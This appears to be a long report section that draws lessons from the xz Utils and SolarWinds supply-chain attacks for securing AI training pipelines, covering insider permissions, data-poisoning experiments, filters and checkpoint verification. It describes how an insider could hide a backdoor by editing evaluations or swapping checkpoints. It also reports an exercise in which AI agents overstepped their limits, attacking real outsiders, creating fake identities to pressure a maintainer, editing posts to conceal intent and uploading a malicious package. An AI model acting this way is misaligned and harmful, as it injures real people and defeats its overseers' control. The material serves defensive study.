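Andres Freund timed an SSH login attempt that was bound to fail. It took 0.299 seconds with the old version of liblzma and 0.807 seconds with the new, backdoored one. The extra time came from the backdoor searching sshd's memory for the functions it needed.

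The slowdown was harder to investigate than to measure because it disappeared when Freund started sshd by hand from a terminal. The backdoor checked for signs that a person was watching and stayed inactive if it found them. It also seemed to detect some debugging tools. Freund worked out which settings it checked for and started sshd without them. He then recorded the processor's steps with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two recordings began to differ.

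Freund first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then found the altered script in the xz project's own tarball. He did not report it to the project because a maintainer appeared to be involved. He wrote that he was not a security researcher and had not analysed everything in the code.

The Valgrind errors had already worried the attackers. The hidden code made wrong assumptions about a program's memory layout, and the errors began to appear on Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan committed a fake fix on 8 March as a distraction, then made the real fix the next day by replacing the two test files. Jia Tan explained that the original files had used random data, while the new ones used a fixed seed so that others could recreate them. Version 5.6.1 could also read additional scripts from any new test file, so the attackers would not need an excuse to change old files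 for the next update.

A change to systemd may have given the attackers another reason to hurry. The idea that libsystemd should stop loading liblzma automatically came up in public in late January. A programmer proposed the change on 29 February, as part of a wider effort to reduce libsystemd's dependencies, and the systemd project accepted it on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, the backdoor would have lost its route to sshd. Cox mentions speculation by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that this prompted the attackers to move faster. That might explain the faults in the first version, but nobody has confirmed it.

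Valsorda wrote that the attack seemed to have been "caught by chance". None of the project's reviews, tests or signatures had exposed it. Freund investigated only because of the delay and the memory errors, and a better-written version of the backdoor might have caused neither.

### How far the two versions had spread

Debian added version 5.6.0 to its development branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March. It also reached Fedora Rawhide, where Red Hat and volunteers test new software, and the Fedora 40 beta. Red Hat's *Urgent security alert for Fedora 41 and Fedora Rawhide users* told people to stop using Rawhide immediately. RH-ISAC's *Red Hat Warns of Urgent XZ Tools Vulnerability, Impacts Major Linux Distros* reports that Kali Linux and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which release updates continuously, were also affected. According to Red Hat's official notice, *CVE-2024-3094*,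 no version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the company's main product for businesses, contained the backdoor.

Jia Tan and others had been pushing Linux distributions to adopt the new version. Jia Tan emailed the Fedora developer Richard Jones to get it into Fedora 40. On 25 March Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. Other unknown accounts supported the request, and one presented the update as an urgent fix for the Valgrind errors. When a Debian contributor questioned the procedure, that account asked for the fix to go ahead without "a policy debate". Debian updated on 27 March. On 28 March, the day Freund sent his private warning, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to update too.

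Przymus and Durieux believe the attackers were aiming for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, which came out on 30 April. As far as they know, nobody ever used the backdoor. Debian still stopped its builds and began reinstalling its build machines in case the malicious library had affected them. According to the Wikipedia article *XZ Utils backdoor*, researchers at the security company Binarly found several Debian images with the backdoor still available for download in August 2025, and Debian chose to keep them online as historical artifacts.

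### Comparing the two attacks

| | SolarWinds | xz |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | Broke into the company's network | Earned a maintainer's trust |
| Preparation before the first backdoored release | At least 14 months | Nearly 28 months |
| Where the backdoor was kept | In malware on the build server | In test files in the public repository |
| How the build differed from the reviewed source | One source file, changed only during the build | One extra script in the release tarball |
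| Who signed the result | SolarWinds, without knowing | Jia Tan |
| Time in circulation before discovery | More than eight months | Five weeks |
| Known victims | Fewer than 100 customers hacked through SUNBURST, by SolarWinds' estimate | None |

*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reviews 106 reports on these two attacks and the Log4j flaw. It classes SolarWinds as an attack through build infrastructure and xz as an attack through people. It counts 94 techniques in SolarWinds and 35 in xz. Much of the difference arises because the SolarWinds intruders went on to steal passwords and emails from their victims, whereas Freund stopped the xz attackers before they reached that stage.

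In both cases, programmers reviewed one version of the source and the build used another. At SolarWinds, the difference existed only on a single server and disappeared when the build finished, so outsiders could not see it. The altered xz script was public for five weeks. Anyone could have found it by comparing the tarball with the repository, although they would have had to distinguish it from a number of legitimate extra files. An independent rebuild could have exposed the backdoor only if it started from the repository rather than the tarball.

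The xz repository also contained most of the malicious code, in test files that reviewers could see but not read. SolarWinds has no equivalent, and this may be the closer precedent for machine learning, since training data and checkpoints are hard to review in the same way.

The signatures were valid in both the SolarWinds and xz attacks. Jia Tan's signature correctly showed that the xz tarball came from an authorised maintainer, so stronger protection for the signing keys would not have helped, just as it would not have helped at SolarWinds.

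To clean up, SolarWinds could rebuild Orion from a repository that the intruders had not modified, but Collin had to recheck everything Jia Tan had contributed. He removed ifunc support and released a clean version, 5.6.2, two months after the discovery. One of the eight malicious commits had nothing to do with SSH. It added a stray full stop at the start of a line in a build file, which silently disabled a feature that limits what xz can do if an attacker takes control of it. The repository lists Collin as the person who committed it, and Cox thinks he probably missed the full stop.

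## Deciding who may change a training pipeline

By early 2024 Jia Tan could do almost every job in the xz project, having taken them over from Lasse Collin one at a time, as Przymus and Durieux show. In December 2022 Jia Tan created, and therefore owned, the project's organisation and repository on GitHub. The bug-report form there listed Jia Tan's email address instead of Collin's. In January 2024 Jia Tan also moved the project's website to GitHub, after a request from an account whose history Przymus and Durieux found less credible than the other accounts' histories.

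Each step the xz Utils attacker took looked like help with the project. Together, the steps let one person add a backdoor, publish it, switch off a test that might have reached it, and read the first complaints. Training pipelines have similar permissions. One is permission to promote a checkpoint, which means choosing it as the starting point for the next stage or as the version customers will use.

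| Power at xz | How Jia Tan used it | Matching power in training | What one person could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging code | Accepted the ifunc feature | Merging training code and data filters | Make a filter skip certain files |
| Adding test files that nobody could read | Hid the backdoor in two of them | Writing datasets | Add examples that teach a hidden behaviour |
| Making the release tarball by hand | Slipped in the extra script | Launching jobs | Train on files or settings that nobody reviewed |
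| Changing test settings | Had OSS-Fuzz switch ifunc off | Editing evaluations | Remove the test that would expose the change |
| Publishing and signing releases | Offered the backdoor to Linux distributions | Promoting checkpoints | Put an altered model in place of the approved one |
| Receiving bug reports, running the website | Could have seen complaints first and answered them | Receiving alerts, keeping the run's records | Dismiss a warning or rewrite the explanation |

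Cesarano and Monperrus note that changing an evaluation's pass mark can change which model is released, even if nobody touches the data or the training code. Edits to evaluations can look routine, as the OSS-Fuzz request did.

### How one person could make a change and hide it

An engineer at a company that is training a coding model might want the model to write a faulty login check whenever the code mentions a particular bank. A few hundred example answers in a post-training dataset would teach it to do so.

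An engineer who can only write datasets can add the examples, but other people control the data filter, the evaluations and the release. Any of them might notice. A second power makes hiding the change much easier:

- If the engineer can also merge code, they can make the data filter skip the new file.
- If the engineer can also edit evaluations, they can delete the test that asks for login checks. The release report then shows no failures.
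- If the engineer can launch jobs and promote checkpoints, they don't need to touch the shared dataset. They take the approved checkpoint, train it for a few more hours on a private file, and promote the result under the approved model's name.

Permission to both launch jobs and promote checkpoints is the most dangerous combination, because someone who has it can swap in a different model while the reviewed code, data and evaluations all stay clean, as the repository did at SolarWinds. The test results are genuine too, but they describe the model from before the swap. The only evidence left is the log entry for the extra job and the hash of the promoted file, so somebody else has to keep the log and check that the hash matches the checkpoint the company tested.

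Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people approve any change to a dataset or data filter, and any release of a model for use. They also recommend an independent check that the released model matches the approved checkpoint, and a log of who approved the model and which tests it went through. The engineer in the example would then need an accomplice, or a colleague who approves changes without reviewing them.

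Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a single automated release system may publish packages, export checkpoints and put models into service, using stored credentials for each. Anyone who can edit that system's settings therefore has most of the powers in the table, even without being formally assigned them.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different stages of data filtering to different teams, so that no insider knows the whole filter well enough to evade it. They concede that dividing the work this way slows it down, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who still see everything.

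### What the remedies proposed after xz would have done

One of many proposals made after the xz attack was to require a second person to approve every change, which GitHub can enforce. Lins and colleagues list this as a possible remedy. At xz the second person would have been Collin. He would probably have approved the two malicious test files, because they came with a plausible explanation and the folder already held many unreadable files. The rule also would not have covered the script that activated the backdoor, because that script never entered the repository.

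A rule about releases would have had a better chance of exposing the backdoor. If Collin had been required to make his own tarball from the repository and compare it with Jia Tan's before they both signed the release, the altered script would have shown up as a difference.

But few volunteer projects have enough people for a second reviewer. Przymus and Durieux estimate that xz's community had around ten active people in its chat channel. Waiting for a second approval would have slowed releases, and the fake accounts were complaining about slow progress. Attackers can also supply the second reviewer. A project that let any regular contributor approve changes might have accepted approval from "Hans Jansen".

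Lins and colleagues describe how Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, avoids this problem. A few people whom the Tor community knows personally run the servers that determine which machines belong to the network, and a majority of those servers must agree. This is much safer than letting people earn authority by contributing, but it limits how many maintainers a project can have.

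Identity checks would have applied in late 2022, when Jia Tan gained the right to change the repository directly. Debian already requires a similar check, in which its package maintainers meet a newcomer in person and inspect their identity document before Debian accepts the newcomer's signing key. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could check identities online with the European Union's digital identity system.

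A lone attacker might have given up at that point. An intelligence service could probably have produced documents, and Lins and colleagues warn that attackers can steal an identity, or bribe or threaten somebody into lending one. Even a genuine passport would not have shown what Jia Tan planned to do. Much of the harm would fall on honest developers. People who write privacy software, for example, could be prosecuted in some countries if their names became public.

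Paying maintainers addresses the cause of the takeover more directly, because Collin was an overworked volunteer whom the fake accounts pressured to accept help. Lins and colleagues expect paid maintainers to spend more time on review and hand fewer sensitive jobs to people they cannot fully trust, and paid maintainers would also cost more to bribe.

It is hard to know whom to pay before an attack. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers around xz in the last stage before the discovery, and 322 people who took part afterwards, when xz was already getting wide attention. A funding scheme in 2023 might also have paid Jia Tan, who was doing much of the work.

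A public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from mainly protects against stolen keys. If a thief signs a release with a maintainer's key, the release appears in the log and the real maintainer can raise the alarm. The two backdoored xz releases would have appeared in such a log as ordinary releases by an authorised maintainer.

Lins and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which each entry also names the exact version of the source code, so that outsiders can rebuild the program and compare. This comparison could have exposed the xz backdoor if the entry had pointed to the repository. Once automated, it would take maintainers little effort. For now, mismatches are too common to be alarming. Only ten of the roughly 61 important Debian packages they examined used the archive that the hosting site generates directly from the repository.

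Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, searched the xz Utils project's records for warning signs that software might have detected in Jia Tan's behaviour. Between January 2022 and June 2024, each of Jia Tan's changes to a file affected 132 lines on average, compared with 47 for Collin. Jia Tan's influence, which they calculated from who had changed which files, peaked at about the time of the malicious changes. The odd timing of those changes was weaker evidence, because Jia Tan had also made some harmless changes at unusual hours.

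Welsh and colleagues also sorted Jia Tan's GitHub messages by features such as sentence length and punctuation. The messages divided best into two groups, which might mean that two people shared the account, or might equally mean that one person wrote differently when answering complaints than when announcing features.

This evidence comes from a single case in which the researchers already knew the culprit. Jia Tan's edits may have been larger partly because they included many translations and documents. Welsh and colleagues acknowledge that automated monitoring can raise many false alarms. Monitoring would have had a further problem at xz, because the alarms would have gone to the maintainers, and Jia Tan was one of them.

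Apart from payment, each of these remedies requires volunteers to do more or put up with more. Przymus and Durieux describe the maintainer's dilemma, which is that examining every helpful stranger too closely drives good contributors away, but not doing so may let an attacker in. The objection is much weaker for a company that trains models, because it pays its reviewers and already knows who they are. For the company, the drawback is delay. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of the controls they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes", which discourage companies from adopting them. Requiring two approvals for every small experiment would be hard to justify, so it makes sense to start with the combinations that let one person hide a change.

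### How many outsiders a developer trusts

A company's own staff can change its training pipeline, and so can anyone who can publish a new version of a package that the pipeline installs.

Cesarano and Monperrus's measurement of 48 open-source projects gives an idea of the scale. They listed the jobs that an AI system needs software for, such as preparing data, scheduling training and answering users' requests. They used a language model to suggest projects for each job and kept only those that a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, showed in production use. They fixed each project at one version and used the standard package managers to list its direct and indirect dependencies.

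The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing those dependencies, and the packages they depend on in turn, gives 11,508 packages and another 309 million lines, for a total of about 392 million. Developers who choose these projects therefore also bring in nearly four lines of dependency code for each line of project code. Shared infrastructure, such as the software that packages programs and monitors machines, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines, so one compromised component there could affect data preparation, training and the finished service at once.

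These figures are counts of packages. The number of people who can change those packages could be much lower, since one person may maintain dozens of small ones, or much higher, since a large project may let hundreds of people approve changes. The 48 projects are a representative selection, not any real company's system, and they include software for serving models to users, which a training cluster doesn't need.

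The method also misses some dependencies. For projects in C and C++, Cesarano and Monperrus counted only the direct ones. They left out software that a program needs at run time but does not declare, such as accelerator drivers. A count of direct dependencies can miss a library like xz, which is written in C and reached the login server through another library.

### Employees have contracts, but also more access

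Unlike the xz project, a company knows its contributors' names, has usually met them, and can fire or sue them. Lins and colleagues think this deters some people but call the protection "rather weak", because a careful attacker will make their actions look like honest mistakes. The law may also help less than it seems. Banerjee and Aarne write that US espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the main computer-crime statute, but as far as they know, no court has tested whether it covers employees who tamper with a model using access they were authorized to have.

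Knowing an employee also doesn't establish who is using the employee's account. The SolarWinds intruders spent months inside the company's systems with stolen credentials.

Insiders at an AI company can do far more than Jia Tan, who controlled one library and had to rely on Linux distributions to adopt it. An engineer who works on post-training may be able to read the data filters, write examples that get past them and start the training job that uses those examples. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this private data less strictly than text from the internet because they expect attacks to come from outside.

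Senior staff are even harder to restrain. An executive can often override a security control, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the investigation afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud and the collapse of Enron as examples of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. A two-person rule protects against an executive only if the second person can refuse without losing their job and the executive cannot switch the rule off.

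### AI agents as contributors

AI agents now also propose changes to software, and in July 2026 one of them tried something close to the xz attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a security exercise: find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. To measure what the models could do, AISI left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

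In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in total. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI's security team noticed the activity only because the agent had sent data through Tor. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of that alert and found no resulting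 harm.

The fake accounts played the same part as "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" had at xz, but the episode took no more than four days. The agent lacked a record of good work, whereas Jia Tan had written more than 500 patches across several projects, by Welsh and colleagues' count. Language models make such a record much easier to build. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan already relied on automatic translation for some contributions. They propose crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody earns a maintainer's trust with work a machine did.

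The test conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the exercise by the intended route, although agents with correct instructions also misbehaved. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it could not establish when they understood that their targets were real.

AISI's researchers then investigated the model's reasoning. In an October blog post, AISI (2026) treated the episode as partly a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as its operators intended or respect their limits. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), the accompanying technical report, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked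 directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

In a separate incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection that most Python software is installed from. Training code depends heavily on Python packages, so an agent working on an unrelated task could end up tampering with another company's training pipeline.

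Inside an AI company, an agent may have direct access to the training pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model with goals its developers did not intend might alter the training of its successor, though they thought current models were probably not capable enough to do this. In the AISI incident, the agent carried out several steps such an attack would need, including disguising what it had done, but this doesn't show that current models could carry out the whole attack.

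A company can limit this risk by giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions, and by having a person approve any change an agent makes to data, evaluations or checkpoints. A second agent is a poor substitute for that person. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. The reviewer also should not rely on the agent's explanation of why a change is safe, because Mythos 5's justifications were often invalid.

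### Trusting the code instead of its author

For some software, a reviewer may not need to trust the author. The code can come with a machine-checked proof, in which a program called a proof checker verifies every logical step between the code and a precise statement of what the code does. The reviewer still has to trust the checker and understand the statement, but it doesn't matter whether a stranger, a spy or an AI model wrote the code or the proof.

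Such proofs have long been rare because they take so much expert work. The best-known example covers the roughly 10,000 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* called such work economically infeasible for the vast majority of software modules. AI models that write proofs could lower the cost.

A proof rules out only what its statement covers. For example, a proof of memory safety can show that a library will not crash with a memory error, whatever input it receives. This is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, but a backdoor does not need one. SUNBURST ran as designed, and Orion could have been proved memory-safe with the backdoor inside. To rule out a backdoor, the statement would have to cover everything the program is allowed to do. For a compression library, the proof would have to show that the library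 returns the right data and does not alter any other program's functions. Writing such a statement is feasible for a small library but very hard for a product like Orion.

The proof also has to apply to the program that users run. A proof about the code in xz's repository would not have covered the script in the tarball. The seL4 proof avoids this gap because it extends from the source code to the compiled program.

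Proofs for 100 libraries would cover less than 1% of the packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted. Model weights are even harder to verify, because nobody can yet define mathematically what it means for a large language model to have no backdoor. In a training pipeline, proofs are most promising for small programs with an exact job, such as the one that compares a checkpoint's hash with the approved value before loading it.

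## Checking the code and data that go into a training run

In both attacks, the build used source code that differed from what reviewers saw, so reviewing the repository more carefully would not have exposed either change.

A company that trains models can have this problem with its code. It has a second problem with its data, because nobody has read most of the files, even when a run uses exactly the ones that staff approved.

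### Closing the gap between repository and release

Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server programs depend on. Only ten used the archive generated from the repository. About 42 used archives that developers had uploaded separately or distributed through another channel, and the researchers could not establish the exact origin of the code for the other nine. Some established projects, such as the mail server Postfix, had no public repository to compare the archive with.

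The study was small and preliminary. A separate archive is not a sign of tampering, because developers of C programs often add a configuration script, generated with a tool called Autoconf, to make the program easier for others to build.

Lins and colleagues suggest several remedies, three of which bear directly on xz:

- **Build from the repository.** If distributions had ignored the xz tarball, they would never have run the altered script, and the code in the test files would have stayed inactive. Debian's packaging tools already support this.
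- **Make tarballs reproducible.** The project publishes the exact steps that turn the repository into the tarball, and outsiders repeat them and compare the results. The hosting site could also run the steps itself, so that no tarball comes from a maintainer's own computer.
- **Generate test files from readable commands.** The repository stores the commands and the tests run them. Jia Tan said that the second pair of malicious test files used a fixed seed so that others could recreate them. Under this rule Jia Tan would have had to supply the commands, and reviewers could have checked the explanation. But the rule would be hard to apply to xz's older test files, many of which programmers had made byte by byte.

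Adoption was slow at first. When writing *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* in April 2025, a year after the attack, Josefsson knew of no regular effort to confirm that published tarballs matched their repositories. Josefsson, who publishes several free-software libraries, set up an automatic service to do this and reproduced the tarballs of five projects, all of them Josefsson's own releases prepared with this check in mind. An attempt to reproduce the tarball of xz 5.8.1, the current version at the time, failed because Josefsson could not identify and recreate the set of tools on the maintainer's computer.

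Linux distributions had put most of their malware-prevention work into reproducible builds, according to interviews with seven maintainers from five distributions in *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (Vu, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024). Reproducible builds do not help if every build starts from the same altered tarball. Only one of the five distributions, Wolfi, actively scanned packages for malware, and three of the researchers work for the company behind it. The study also tested six open-source scanners, most of which raised many false alarms and seldom found real malware. Practice may have improved since these two reports.

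### Fixing the code and recording the data

A company can close the same gap in its training code by tying each run to an exact version. Git, the system most programmers use to store source code, identifies every saved version by a hash that depends on its contents and history. If engineers configure a job to load its data filter from the version that reviewers approved, identified by its hash, the job will use that version or fail, rather than use whatever "latest" version is in the repository that day.

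Outside packages need the same treatment. Pinning a job to an older LiteLLM release would have kept out the malicious release of early 2026, which a job that always installed the newest version could have picked up. Pinning only keeps out later changes, though, so a company that had pinned xz 5.6.0 would have kept the backdoor.

Settings can matter as much as code. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing the rules for routing incoming data or retrying failed downloads can alter a dataset's contents.

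Developers can also fix the version of the data by taking a snapshot, a copy that nobody changes, and recording a hash for each file. If a company approves a snapshot on Monday and starts training on Friday, the training job can recompute the hashes before it reads the files and stop if someone has replaced even one document since Monday. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check periodically, using storage that prevents overwriting, and keeping copies in several places. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS already let developers specify the exact snapshot a training run uses.

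Hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist of web links, because a page that was harmless when the list was compiled can change later. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that attackers could buy expired web addresses that well-known datasets still pointed to. If the list includes a hash of each original file, a company that downloads the files later can detect whether they have changed.

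Banerjee and Aarne also recommend logging every filter and transformation, because a hash of the finished dataset cannot be used to determine how it was made. A log might show that a crawl on 3 March collected 40 million pages, that version 12 of the spam filter removed 9 million, and that a search for duplicates removed 6 million more, leaving 25 million. If someone later discovers a batch of poisoned pages, investigators can trace which steps failed to remove them and which models were trained on them.

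For web text, the log should include each page's address and the time of download. For synthetic text, it should include the name of the model that wrote it, because models can pass on hidden traits through text that looks harmless. Banerjee and Aarne want extra scrutiny for data from outside suppliers, but they note that suppliers still lack good ways to prove nobody has tampered with their data.

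An attacker could also tamper with a filter, either by replacing it with a worse one or by corrupting the examples that developers use to train it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known-bad samples among the incoming data. If the filter lets them through, somebody may have tampered with it. This tests the filter that ran, while a review of the filter's source code would miss a temporary swap like the one at SolarWinds. The samples have to go through the same job as the real data, and a later step has to remove any that the filter misses.

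A filter's rare failures are hard to detect by planting bad samples. To be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 bad samples, a developer would have to plant about 3,000 and see the filter catch every one. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of poison the developer thought to plant.

Banerjee and Aarne also propose keeping the filters secret so that attackers cannot practise against them. Developers of fully open models instead publish their data sources and filtering tools, and Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use this information to get past the filters. But publication also lets outsiders find problems. Freund, for example, could trace the xz backdoor because both the tarball and the repository were public.

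### Why a matching hash is not enough

The xz test files, which reviewers could see but not read, are the closest thing in either attack to training data. Checking their hashes would not have helped, because a hash can only show that a file matches the approved version, and the attacker, Jia Tan, had approved these files. Similarly, if a web crawl already contains poisoned pages when a company takes its snapshot, every later hash check of that snapshot will pass.

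A person can read any single web page, but there are too many to read them all. The remedy of storing commands in place of files applies only to synthetic data, because text that people wrote was not generated by commands. For synthetic data, a developer can keep the program, instructions and seed that produced the text so that others can examine them.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of that data. If an attack needed 0.1%, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. An attacker would need to supply a billion tokens to poison a trillion-token dataset.

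The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three different seeds, for 72 models in total.

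The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured it by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. The same number of documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data. One possible reason the same number worked on both is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the additional clean text. The exact threshold is between 100 and 250 documents and could still differ by model size.

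Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

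The experiment leaves much unknown about the most advanced models. Even Olmo 3's main training stage used about 21 times as much text as the experiment's largest run. Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training, which might remove a backdoor. They also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents, and an attacker would usually want something more useful than gibberish.

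### Later experiments

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) filled in some of these gaps. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with poison only in the pretraining data. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command when it encountered a trigger.

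The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the 4-billion-weight model, 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% for the largest model. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without a trigger.

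That was a large dose of poison. In a separate series of single runs with the weaker trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the dose from 0.1% to 2,500 documents, and the attack's success rate fell from 20% of requests to 1.4%. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the earlier experiment. An amount of text that reliably taught models to write gibberish therefore had little effect when the behaviour was more complex and had to survive post-training. The low success rates are also noisy, since a dose 20 times larger succeeded on only 0.8% of requests.

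Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model, so their results cannot show whether this kind of backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the number mattered in fine-tuning, but that a hidden action that stole users' login details needed at least 750 poisoned examples.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that more of the backdoor survived post-training as models grew. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted text that favoured one company over a rival. At a dose of 0.1%, the planted text shifted the preferences of a 65-million-weight model by 18.6 percentage points and those of a 1.3-billion-weight model by 19.0. After clean post-training, the shift was 7.4 points in the smaller model and 2.6 in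 the larger one.

Post-training might erase a general preference more easily than a reaction to a specific trigger. But the two teams also used different models and post-training, so the cause is uncertain. Extending either trend to models hundreds of times larger would be a guess.

### How much filters remove

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would get through the public filters that produced Olmo 3's data. They simulated comments on web pages instead of posting any on real sites. Of 181,857 pages in a recent web crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750.

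The filters did not detect the poison, since pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. Most pages failed because of their length, language or writing quality, and the filters kept or rejected each page as a whole. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, placing less trust in pages with open comment forms, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to see what visitors have added. The last check resembles comparing a tarball with its repository.

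Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of strange strings that cause a model to output gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning.

A filter designed to catch poison could do better. Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to work out how accurate it would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens, are enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data.

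Souly and colleagues give a higher average length of 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise the total to 420 million.

| Poison removed by the filter | Documents to plant | Tokens, at 1,150 per document | Tokens, at 1,680 per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 420,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 42 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 420 million |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

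- **The number of documents stays at 250.** The imagined model is nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.
- **The attacker wants simple behaviour that survives post-training.** The results from Hu and colleagues suggest that a more useful backdoor would need far more poison.
- **The attacker does not adapt to the filter.** Someone who knew how it worked could write text that passed more often, and would then need to plant less.
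- **The filter never removes good text.** Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of good text would throw away about a trillion tokens to catch less than 300 million.

Even under these assumptions, the attacker would have to plant 250,000 similar documents instead of 250 to get past the filter, and the larger number is easier to notice. Filtering is therefore worth doing, but a company cannot treat filtered data as safe.

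Checking each batch of data separately can also miss a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples can be harmless alone but create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data. The researchers told one copy of a small language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a second copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of them never answered in German.

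The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The poison was much weaker without the ordinary lists. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone give the model no basis for linking German to the name Michael in particular, because the name and the number task always appear together. In their account, the ordinary lists contain the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the obvious difference. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with other data, including examples that made a model somewhat more likely to give harmful answers.

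A company might fine-tune a small model on a purchased dataset, find nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create a backdoor by adding the dataset to its own clean data. The test files in xz were also inactive until the build combined them with the altered script. Clarke and colleagues showed the effect only in fine-tuning and in a small image classifier, and it works only if the poisoned examples share a feature that the clean ones lack. Their result is still a good reason to test the final mixture as well as its parts.

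### Whether data or code is the main way in

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main route for tampering with a model. Anyone can publish text that a company may later collect, whereas changing a company's code requires access to its systems or to software it uses. They also argue that crude changes to the weights are easier to detect, because a company can compare the model's performance with that of saved checkpoints. Their study excludes attacks that slow down training infrastructure, though they call such attacks "quite plausible".

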